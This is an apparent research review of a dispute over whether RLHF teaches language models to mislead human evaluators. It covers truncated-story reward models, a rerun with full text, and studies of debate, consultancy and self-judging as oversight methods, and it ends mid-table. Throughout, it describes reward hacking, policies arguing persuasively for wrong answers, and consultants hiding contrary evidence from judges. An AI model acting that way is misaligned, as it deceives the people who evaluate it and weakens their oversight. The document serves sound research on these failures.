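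The policies in the original human study may have collapsed in the same way, but this is less certain. Wen and colleagues' published examples include some arguments for A and some for B, but these could come from two separately trained policies, each favouring a different letter.

The programming half of the study showed a similar pattern, with approval up by 14.3 points and the false-positive rate up from 29.6% to 47.9%. Chandna and colleagues estimate that the code for this half cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions. It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find harder to check.

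### How often was the opening enough?

Shortening a story does no harm if the remaining part contains the answer. To estimate how often it did, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the full story, the shortened story, the question and both options. They asked it to argue for one option using the full story, then decide whether the shortened story contained enough information to reach the same answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

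The first step also tested whether GPT-4o could follow the stories well enough to answer questions about them. It could, choosing the correct answer for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions. It may have been less accurate at the second step, which had no answer key. When it chose a wrong answer in the first step, as it did for 5% of the training questions and 8% of the validation questions, it then judged whether the opening supported that wrong answer.

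Two features of the prompt could bias the estimate in opposite directions. The word "unambiguously" sets a strict standard that excludes openings that only make one option more likely, although a policy could still learn from such hints. GPT-4o had also just read the whole story, so it may have recognized clues in the opening that would mean nothing to someone who had read only the opening.

A rough calculation suggests the result is about right. The opening the policy received is about 9% of an average passage. If each question depended on one sentence, and those sentences were spread evenly through the passage, about 9% of questions would be answerable from the opening. GPT-4o's figures imply 11% to 14%. Many questions need more than one sentence, which should lower the share, but openings introduce characters and settings, which may raise it.

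### A ceiling of about 56%

These figures limit how accurate the policy could have become, even with a perfect reward. Let d be the share of questions that the opening settles. A policy that answers all of these correctly and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of

d + (1 − d) / 2

If d is 12%, the ceiling is 0.12 + 0.44 = 56%. With GPT-4o's separate estimates, it is 55.7% on the training questions and 56.8% on the validation questions.

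The policy started at about 52% accuracy, so even a perfect reward could have added only about four points. Flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general.

The calculation assumes that the options contain no clues, so a policy without the evidence is right exactly half the time. The resulting ceiling is probably too low, since QuALITY's options do contain some clues. Pang and colleagues found a gain over guessing with four options, but it does not carry over directly to two, because the wrong option that remains is the most tempting one. If clues in the wording let a policy guess correctly 60% of the time, the ceiling becomes 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.6, or about 65%. A policy that remembered some of the stories from pretraining could score even higher. Clues in the options may also account for part of the gain in the control trained on the answer key.

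### Why did people with the passage accept wrong answers?

Unlike the reward models, the human evaluators could check an argument against the story. If a policy learns to please a judge that cannot see the story, one might expect it to fail to convince people who can, so the rise in false positives needs a further explanation.

Lack of time is the most likely reason. The average passage is about 3,900 words, which takes more than 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An evaluator with three minutes could read about a fifth of it and had to search the rest. A search can quickly show that a quotation is missing from the passage, but finding the scene that contradicts a genuine quotation takes much longer.

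Some of the evaluators' comments suggest that they relied on the argument more than on the passage. For a question about a pilot's schizophrenic tendencies, the correct example was his belief that an old faucet was a radium pistol, but the trained policy argued for his dreams about his wife and never mentioned a pistol. Although the story was on the same screen, the evaluator accepted the policy's answer, partly because they took this omission as a sign that the other option was wrong.

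Wen and colleagues had predicted that a policy that learned to persuade the reward model would also persuade people, because the two share weaknesses. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, which fits this prediction, and the faults in the code do not change that result. But the policy had been trained with most of each story missing, using reward models that could not have recognized a correct answer. The 24-point increases are therefore weak evidence of what RLHF does when both models have the text.

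## What changed when both were given the whole story?

Chandna and colleagues repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the whole story. They expected accuracy to rise and the policy to have much less incentive to mislead the reward model. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70%.

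They then ran an ablation, withholding the story again to measure what it contributed. Accuracy stayed near chance, as they had predicted, but it did not fall as it had with the original code. The missing text therefore explains the lack of progress better than it explains the reward hacking.

### Three changes at once

The rerun differed from the original experiment in three main ways. Both the reward model and the policy received the whole story. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B instead of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose context window is too small for an average story. Chandna and colleagues also rewrote the prompts for both models.

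The original policy gave its answer first and then its argument, whereas the new policy gave its argument first and its answer in the last line. A language model writes each word based on the words before it, so an argument can affect the answer only if it comes first. With the new order, training that improves the argument may also improve the answer.

The policy's new task is to write a persuasive argument of up to 300 words with direct quotes from the story. According to the prompts, a program marks the verified quotes for the judge. The policy's prompt also describes verified quotes as crucial and mentions deductions for unverified ones.

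The reward model's new prompt contains the story, the question, both options and the argument, followed by a rough scoring scale. A wrong answer with an incorrect argument should score low, a right answer with an incorrect argument medium, and a right answer with a correct argument high. A reward model that followed this scale would put correctness ahead of style, which training on chat preferences does not necessarily teach it to do.

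When Chandna and colleagues switched models, they also adjusted the learning rate, its schedule and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Comparing the original experiment with the rerun therefore cannot separate the effect of providing the whole story from the effects of the newer model, new prompts and new settings.

### What did the new reward model learn from?

Wen and colleagues trained their general reward model on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Chandna and colleagues also describe theirs as fine-tuned on human preference data, which suggests a similar source. But their new judging prompt, printed under the heading "Reward model training prompt", has room for one story and one argument, not two chat replies.

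They may have trained the reward model on chat comparisons and used the new prompt only to score the policy's answers, or they may have trained it on arguments about QuALITY stories, with labels for right and wrong. Their description fits either, and they don't report how well the reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

How to interpret the rerun depends on what the reward model was trained on. If it learned only from chat comparisons, then ordinary preferences plus the story were enough to train a policy to answer more accurately, which would be encouraging for standard RLHF. If it learned from labeled QuALITY arguments, some of the improvement came from the labels, and the rerun would then resemble the control in which Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for matching the answer key.

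The reward model differed from the one in the original experiment, so its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The proxy reward rose in both experiments, but the curves can't show which increase was larger.

### From chance to about 70%

Chandna and colleagues give two sets of figures for the rerun. In a note comparing their results with the original ones, accuracy rises from 49% to 72%. In the appendix, it rises from 36% to 70% over 30,000 answers. They don't explain the difference, but the appendix contains a likely reason for the low starting figure.

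Because the policy now argued before it answered, it sometimes reached its length limit without giving an answer. Incomplete responses rose temporarily during the first 75 of 536 training steps, while the policy was learning the format, and accuracy dipped at the same time. An accuracy of 36% on questions with two options is well below the 50% expected from guessing. If half of the completed answers were right, about 28% of the responses contained no answer, and learning to finish would be enough to raise accuracy to 50%.

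The 49% figure is therefore the better starting point, which makes the gain in question answering about 23 points, not 34. Chandna and colleagues attribute the gap between their 49% and the original 52% to less thorough imitation training before reinforcement learning.

The policy's final accuracy was 72%, which it would reach if it knew the answers to 44% of the questions and guessed on the rest. That is far below the 92% to 95% that GPT-4o achieved with the whole story, but well above the ceiling of about 56% for a policy that has only the opening and no clues from the options. To reach 72% with the opening alone, the policy would have had to guess correctly, from the wording of the options, on 68% of the questions the opening doesn't answer. It more likely learned to use the rest of the story.

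In the rerun, the policy's answers also became fairly balanced between A and B, whereas with the original code it had given the same letter about 98% of the time. A reward that depends on the story should have this effect, because a policy that always answers "B" loses reward whenever the story supports A.

It is less clear how much the policy learned about reading. Llama 3.1 may already have been able to answer many of these questions, and training may mainly have taught it to apply that ability in the required format. Chandna and colleagues don't report a test of the same model with the story and a good prompt but without reinforcement learning, which would help to separate gains in reading from better use of an existing ability.

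### What happened when they withheld the story again?

The rise to 72% could have come from the newer model or the new prompts. To check, Chandna and colleagues kept both, removed the story from the reward model's input and cut the policy's story back to its opening. (They number their changes in two different ways, so the label on this run can be misread as meaning that the policy had the whole story.)

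| | Llama 2, answer first | Llama 3.1, reasoning first, new judge prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model has no story, policy has the opening** | about 52% to about 50% | stayed near 50% |
| **Both have the whole story** | not run | 49% to 72% |

The right-hand column is the best evidence in the dispute that access to the text matters. Both rows use the same model and prompts, but accuracy differs by about 20 points. A newer model and a prompt that asks for reasoning did little to improve accuracy when the story was missing.

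The top row is harder to reconcile with Chandna and colleagues' claim that the reward hacking in the original training runs was "entirely due" to the missing text. They define reward hacking as a rise in the proxy reward together with a fall in accuracy. By that definition, it had already disappeared in the ablation, before anyone restored the story. If the missing text were the only cause, removing the text again should have brought the reward hacking back.

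Their results fit the weaker claim that missing text was one necessary condition for the reward hacking, and Llama 2 or the old prompts were another. But the policy based on Llama 2 might have become less accurate even with the whole story. Filling the empty cell in the table would help decide between these explanations. That would require a model comparable to Llama 2 but with a longer context window, trained with the old prompts.

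Chandna and colleagues noticed the problem and argue that the original result is fragile either way. If the newer model made the reward hacking disappear, the result may not carry over to other models. If the new prompts did, it may not hold once the setup is made even slightly more realistic. They also doubt that Llama 2 would have misled its reward model as much with the whole story, because it could have gained so much by answering correctly. That is a reasonable expectation, but they did not test it.

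Their definition also makes the disappearance of reward hacking look larger than it was. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so the change from "reward hacking" to "no reward hacking" may amount to a couple of points. Wen and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50% is still hacking its reward, so the ablation could still count as reward hacking.

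The quote checks are another possible explanation. If the program kept marking quotes in the ablation, the reward model still had some information about the story, because it could see which quotations were invented. A policy that had only the opening could then earn little by making up evidence. Chandna and colleagues don't say whether the checks stayed on, so the ablation may have withheld slightly less than the original code did.

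### What the runs cannot separate

In each of the new runs, the reward model and the policy either both had the story or both lacked it, so the runs don't show how much each contributed to the 20-point difference. In theory, restoring the story to only one of them should help much less. Two more runs, one giving the story only to the reward model and one giving it only to the policy, would have tested this.

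Existing evidence does not show how much of the gain in the rerun came from the reward model's access to the whole story. The closest evidence is the control trained on the answer key, in which accuracy rose although the policy probably had only the shortened stories. But that policy was based on Llama 2, and the control used an answer key instead of a reward model, which has to read the story and may misjudge it.

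Chandna and colleagues also did few runs, because they had a small academic computing budget, could train only one policy at a time and often waited days for hardware. A difference of 20 points is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. But the claim that reward hacking disappeared in the ablation depends on the difference between accuracy that falls slightly and accuracy that stays flat, which is small enough that it could be a fluke.

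They did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward model. They see no reason it would avoid the same problem, since it also learned and scored answers without the story. They are probably right about that, but giving it the story may not fix the problem equally well. It would need new training with stories in its input to make use of them, and nobody has measured what it would then reward.

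### Would people have been misled less?

The rerun did not include a human study either. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy must learn to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, so a policy that doesn't exploit its reward model is unlikely to mislead them.

Although the policy became more accurate, its arguments for wrong answers may have become harder to reject. After the rerun, 28% of its answers were still wrong, and it had trained under instructions to be persuasive and to support its claims with genuine quotations.

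Suppose that people's false-positive rate had risen as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, evaluators would have accepted wrong answers on roughly 24% of all questions at first and 20% afterward. If accuracy had stayed at 49%, the later figure would have been about 36%. Users would therefore receive slightly fewer convincing errors overall, but they would be worse at recognizing an error when they met one.

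The rerun therefore counts against the view that RLHF fails to improve accuracy on this task. It leaves open whether RLHF makes the remaining errors more convincing, which was the main question of the human study.

### Was the missing text part of the design?

When Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique in December 2025, they included a reply from Wen and colleagues. The ICLR 2026 version mentions the main defense but leaves out the reply.

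In the reply, Wen and colleagues explain that they deliberately used flawed reward models to study what happens when a policy learns from flawed supervision. They did not train or prompt the policy to deceive anyone, nor did they reward deception directly. They argue that many ordinary reward functions can be exploited, and that using one does not amount to eliciting bad behavior on purpose. They consider the effect on people still unintended because the flaws of their reward models differ enough from those of human evaluators.

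They say that withholding the story from the reward model simulates people who have no time to check a long article. They also point to earlier debate experiments in which the judges did not have the text. They defend shortening the stories by saying that truncation is common in popular training software, including the library they used. Leading laboratories may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other companies may not.

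The comparison with hurried people is partly justified, since a developer who collects feedback under time pressure will get flawed labels. But the hurried evaluators in the human study could search the passage for a name or a quotation, while the reward model could not look anything up. Its task-specific version had also learned from evaluators who worked without a time limit, so its training data did not reflect hurried judgments. A closer simulation would train a reward model on hurried readers' verdicts and include the passage in its input.

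The appeal to earlier experiments is weaker because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in those experiments had aids such as verified quotes and opposing arguments. This applies directly to the task-specific reward model, which learned from the verdicts of judges in such experiments but then had to score a single argument without any check on its quotations. The reply also gives no specific reason for leaving the story out of the general reward model's input, even though the rerun used that model.

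No argument about flawed supervision explains why the policy should lack the story, because truncation limits what the policy can learn no matter who supervises it. The computing power needed for long inputs is a real constraint, as Chandna and colleagues found. But Llama 2 can take much longer inputs than the truncated stories, and a developer with little computing power could have chosen shorter texts or passages that contained the deciding evidence.

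### What had the paper disclosed?

Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions the missing information, and they take this as a sign that the omission was a mistake. That goes too far for the task-specific reward model, because the appendix table lists its inputs without the story. The table supports Wen and colleagues' statement that they left the story out deliberately.

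The same table is less helpful to readers on the policy because it doesn't show that the policy's input was cut. The main text describes the task as long-passage question answering with passages of about 5,000 tokens, so a reader would naturally assume that the policy had the full passages during training.

The larger problem is how Wen and colleagues described the whole experiment. In the paper, they present it as a study of "standard, innocuous practices", but in the reply they call it a model organism, which is a model that researchers build to exhibit a problem so that they can study it. A model organism can be valuable under artificial conditions if readers know what they are, but evidence about standard practice has to come from conditions that resemble it.

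Both sides spend much of the argument on intention. Chandna and colleagues think that the faults make the experiment more like earlier studies, which used deliberately misleading models. Wen and colleagues answer that intention is a matter of degree and that they still consider the effect unintended. On a literal reading, a bug makes the result more unintended. But intention has little bearing on what a developer can learn from the experiment. A developer needs to know whether the same thing would happen in training runs where the policy and the reward model have the document, and the original experiment can't show that.

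### The claims that survive

Chandna and colleagues found no fault in how Wen and colleagues collected the human evaluators' verdicts, so the rise in false positives still holds for policies trained with most of each story missing. It remains a useful warning about what such training can do.

The programming half of the study has a sounder design. Its proxy ran each program on two simple tests, so no reward model had to judge a text it hadn't seen. Chandna and colleagues also write that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened problem descriptions and the limit on program length explained most of the effect. But the statistical evidence is weaker than for QuALITY. Only ten people evaluated the programs, and the test for a rise in their error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

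Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in deployed products. Those cases involved feedback from users, who rate replies while using a product. Wen and colleagues set out to study the more common kind of RLHF, which relies on annotators hired to compare outputs. Users and annotators may reward different things, so evidence about one group is only indirect evidence about the other.

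In the version for ICLR 2026, Chandna and colleagues describe their experimental evidence as partial and rely mainly on the faults in the code. Those faults are stronger evidence because anyone can inspect the code, while the rerun changed too much at once to identify a single cause. Neither side appears to have published a further reply, and nobody appears to have repeated the human study with the whole story given to both the policy and the reward model.

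## Which partial forms of access help a judge who cannot read the document?

In the debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cited, judges had quotes and opposing arguments instead of the story. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups measured how much these aids help, mostly on QuALITY. Tests from 2025 and 2026 use newer models but different tasks.

### Four levels of access to the same stories

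Khan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of consultancy and debate. GPT-4-Turbo argued about two-option questions on 7,000-token stories that the judge never saw. In consultancy, one copy of the model defended an assigned answer, which was right half the time, and replied to questions. In debate, two copies defended opposite answers and could attack each other's arguments. Both protocols lasted three rounds and had a limit of 900 words per transcript, so debate could not produce better results just by giving the judge more to read.

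The table compares these protocols with a naive judge and a full-text judge. Since right and wrong answers were equally common, discrimination is twice the accuracy, minus one.

| What the judge had | Accuracy, model judge | Accuracy, human judges | Discrimination, model judge | Discrimination, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question and options only (naive)** | 48% | 60% | −0.04 | 0.20 |
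| **One argument with quotes (consultancy)** | 54% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| **Two opposing arguments with quotes (debate)** | 76% | 88% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| **The whole story** | 92.5% | not tested | 0.85 | not tested |

The naive model judge did no better than guessing, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo did not remember the stories. Consultancy barely improved on this, while debate raised discrimination to 0.52, with the same maximum transcript length as consultancy. People learned much more from a single consultant than the model did, but they also did better with debate than with consultancy.

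These figures come from small samples. The main comparison used 47 questions, and the score for naive human judges came from a separate experiment with 24 questions. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy for the model judge and closed about 60% of the gap between the naive judge and the full-text judge.

Human judges also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. When Khan and colleagues dropped debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were correct. A developer could withhold the reward whenever the judge is unsure, though this would work less well with the model judges, which were consistently overconfident.

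*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, though consultancy may look artificial. A reward model that scores a single answer and its argument is in that position too.

### What a verified quote can and cannot show

Khan and colleagues used a program that searched the story for each quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. They instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations, although model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified ones too.

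Khan and colleagues measured what quotes contributed by running three versions of debate and consultancy with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The arguing models could use only prose, only quotes, or both. In both protocols, the judge was least accurate with prose alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotes alone, so adding prose to the quotes helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still used prose and quotes together in their main experiments because people find that format more natural.

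An earlier study with human judges found similar results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a QuALITY passage. Some had only the passage, some also had short extracts that writers had chosen to support each answer, and some had the passage, the extracts and the writers' arguments. The workers were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and extracts, so adding the arguments did not help.

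Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 74.8% of the time without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. These judges could search the passage themselves, so the arguments had less to add than they would for a judge without the passage.

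An exact match guarantees that a quotation's wording is accurate, but not that the quotation supports the answer. One question in the second study is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship warns that its masters "will be displeased" if the humans arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

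The quotes are genuine, and the argument is plausible to anyone who hasn't read the story, but the story never mentions bounty hunters. Elsewhere, the ship explains that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers. A single consultant arguing for bounty hunters could leave this line out, and a judge would have to guess that it existed to ask for it, whereas an opponent with access to the story can quote it to the judge.

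The example also shows a limit of quotation, since no quote can prove that something is absent from a story. The opponent can claim that the story contains no bounty hunters and challenge the other side to quote a passage that mentions one, but the judge must then treat a failure to do so as evidence.

### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to imitate the pressure of training on a judge's scores. The arguing model wrote N versions of each argument, and a second model, which had no access to the story, kept the one it rated most persuasive. The second model was usually GPT-4-Turbo, which also served as the judge. The main results in the table above used 16 versions.

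In consultancy, judge accuracy fell as N increased. Selection made consultants more persuasive, but it helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out poor at defending wrong answers, so they have more room to improve at it. Selection also gives them a chance to find deceptive approaches.

In debate, more persuasive models made judges more accurate. Both debaters benefited from selection, but the one with the right answer gained more, probably because the story contains more support for the right answer and better debaters find more of it. Consistent with this, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes.

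The consultancy result shows a risk of training a policy against a judge who can't read the document. The consultants had read the whole story and could quote it, but selecting for the judge's approval made the judge worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Verified quotes don't prevent this when the policy alone decides which quotes the judge sees.

The improvement in debate may be less robust, since it shrank when a model other than the judge selected the arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that choosing the best of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without clearly changing judge accuracy, although there the debating model compared its own arguments instead of estimating how the judge would respond. Best-of-N can also only pick among arguments that a model already produces, whereas reinforcement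 learning, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies for debate, can teach it new ones.

### When people do the arguing

Language models in 2023 were not very good at defending wrong answers, so experiments with them may have underestimated the danger of a skilled liar. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) therefore used human debaters and consultants, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges were also human and saw only the parts of the document that the debaters or consultants chose to quote.

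Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with a person, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued instead, they were right about equally often in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%).

GPT-4 scored high in consultancy because it was bad at defending wrong answers. It convinced the judge of them only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. GPT-4 was also a weak debater, quoting about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did and often repeating quotes it had already used.

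Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy by six points in debate and lowered it by six points in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern when they made models more persuasive. The differences in Michael and colleagues' study are each too small to establish the trend, but the two studies increased skill in quite different ways and got the same result.

The mistakes in consultancy and debate also differed. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the shares were 74% and 67%. More capable models should reduce the debate mistakes because they would choose better evidence, but they could make the consultancy mistakes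 more common because they would also be better at hiding evidence.

Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or roughly 170 words, even though Michael and colleagues had chosen questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context. A judge can therefore do well with very little of a document if two informed opponents choose the passages. But in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the right answer was hard to prove with quotes.

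### Is it the argument or the second set of evidence?

In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge receives evidence for both answers and each side can respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates these two differences with double consultancy, in which the judge reads one case for each answer but neither consultant replies to the other.

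| | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier questions** | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| **Harder questions** | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points in both rows. A second, independent case accounts for nearly all of that gain on the easier questions and a little over half on the harder ones. A case for the other answer helps the judge most, and rebuttal adds something when the question is hard.

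Longer exchanges also brought little benefit in other experiments. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut three rounds to one. A developer who can't show the judge the document could therefore start with one short argument for each answer, supported by verified quotes, and add rebuttals only if they help in testing.

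Human judges may need the extra rounds more. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came when the judge ended the debate after the opening statements, before either side could expose the other's mistakes.

### When the policy chooses its own answer

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have criticized assigned-answer consultancy as a benchmark. Forcing a model to defend a wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice, where a policy usually defends the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also examined open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, the consultant chose the right answer 88% of the time.

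Judges were about as convinced by consultants who had chosen the wrong answer as by those who had chosen the right one. Such judges can still have high accuracy if the consultant is usually right. A judge that accepts every answer from a consultant who is right 88% of the time is also right 88% of the time, but its false-positive rate is 100% and it does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

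In open debate, a second model argues against the first model's choice. Judges rejected right answers slightly more often than in open consultancy, and wrong answers much more often. Most of the answers on the hidden-text tasks were right, so overall accuracy was lower. Although a developer who compared only judge accuracy would choose open consultancy, open debate is better for producing a training signal because its judges can distinguish more of the wrong answers from the right ones.

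### Missing text and missing skill

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who lack skill as well as those who lack the text. Across nine tasks, Gemini Pro 1.5 argued before judges that were mostly weaker. In three tasks, including QuALITY, only the arguing models had the source text. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the arguing models. The ninth task combined text and images.

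When the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. Gemma did no better with a debate between two stronger models than with no help. All the judges, including Gemma, did best when given the full text.

When the judge lacked only skill, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Compared with answering directly, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear change, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse. Much of debate's success on QuALITY may therefore come from giving the judge missing passages rather than helping it reason.

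Tests with newer models suggest that debate can sometimes also help a judge who lacks skill rather than access. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges the complete task, either a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In consultancy, one model proposed a solution and defended it. Debate added a critic who could agree or disagree. Judges reached better verdicts with debate than with consultancy in three of five model pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points.

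Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarizing them. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairings. When only the critic has the document, the critic should easily meet the first condition. The second is harder, because a judge without the document can check little beyond the quotes.

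*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with human judges on factual claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o was given reference sources and had to cite them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time.

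In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy. Results for model judges varied: in one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

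Neither study hid a long document that settled the answer, so neither updates the QuALITY figures. Nobody appears to have repeated the hidden-story comparison with current models. A repeat would first have to test a naive judge, which sees only the question and options, because a newer model might remember the stories. If that judge scored well above chance, its accuracy after a debate would no longer measure what the debate contributed.

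### Showing the judge the policy's reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer could show this reasoning to the judge. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. let their arguing models reason in private notes, which they withheld from the judge. The reasoning might contain evidence that the final argument leaves out, such as a passage that lowered the policy's confidence in its answer.

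In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked model judges whether answers were correct, first without the reasoning behind them and then with it. Neither the judges nor the answering model had a source passage. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the answers came from the small model Qwen3-8B, and only 23.2% were right. The table shows acceptance rates calculated from the published error figures, which are shares of all answers.

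| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Discrimination, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| **GPT-4o** | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

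Qwen3-8B, judging answers from another run of the same model, accepted nearly everything once it could read the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead rejected far more answers than it had without the reasoning. Its agreement with the answer key rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but mainly because most answers were wrong and it had become stricter. It also rejected many more right answers, so it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

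Only DeepSeek-V3.1 became better at separating right answers from wrong ones when it saw the reasoning. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, its discrimination fell from 0.47 to 0.25. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, all the judges accepted more answers, which suggests that polished reasoning can mislead strong judges as well.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether judges responded to the content of the reasoning or to how smoothly it read. They inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, so a judge allowed to reason first might be less affected.

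If the policy has read the document, its reasoning may quote real passages, but a judge without the document can't tell them from invented ones. Running the quote check on the reasoning as well as the argument would let the judge tell them apart, but it wouldn't reveal passages that the policy read and never mentioned.

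## Can a stronger judge, several judges or a trained opponent replace access to the document?

A developer who can't show the judge the document might instead use a more capable judge, a panel of judges, or a second model trained to attack the policy's answers. Researchers have tested all three as protections against reward hacking, mostly on mathematics problems, where the judge sees the whole problem. Only two of the training experiments below hid a document from the judge, and both used debate. The others show how much these methods help a judge that has all the information it needs but still makes mistakes.

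### How far acceptance can rise above accuracy

In Zhou's main experiment on judges without a reference answer, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote several answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and then judged them itself. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The experiment deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning first. After two rounds of self-play, its acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed near 0.20.

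The judge's two error rates determine how far acceptance can exceed accuracy. Let c be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Subtracting c from the acceptance rate, c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f, gives

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − c)f − cm

Before training, c was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51. Self-play raised f above 0.9 and the gap to 0.74. The gap can't exceed 1 − c, because f is at most 1. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09, although the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

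The formula also applies to questions about documents. If a policy lacks the story and gets half of its two-option questions right, the gap can be at most 0.5. Chandna and colleagues' policy reached 72% accuracy with the whole story, which limits the gap to 0.28.

Zhou also ran a control that rewarded the same model for matching the reference answer. The gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points, so the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. But the inflation doesn't always occur. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two.

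### Why a panel accepts the same wrong answers

Zhou then gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers to judges that were not used in its training. The table shows one of the three runs, before and after self-play. The panel accepts an answer only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B (the policy itself)** | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
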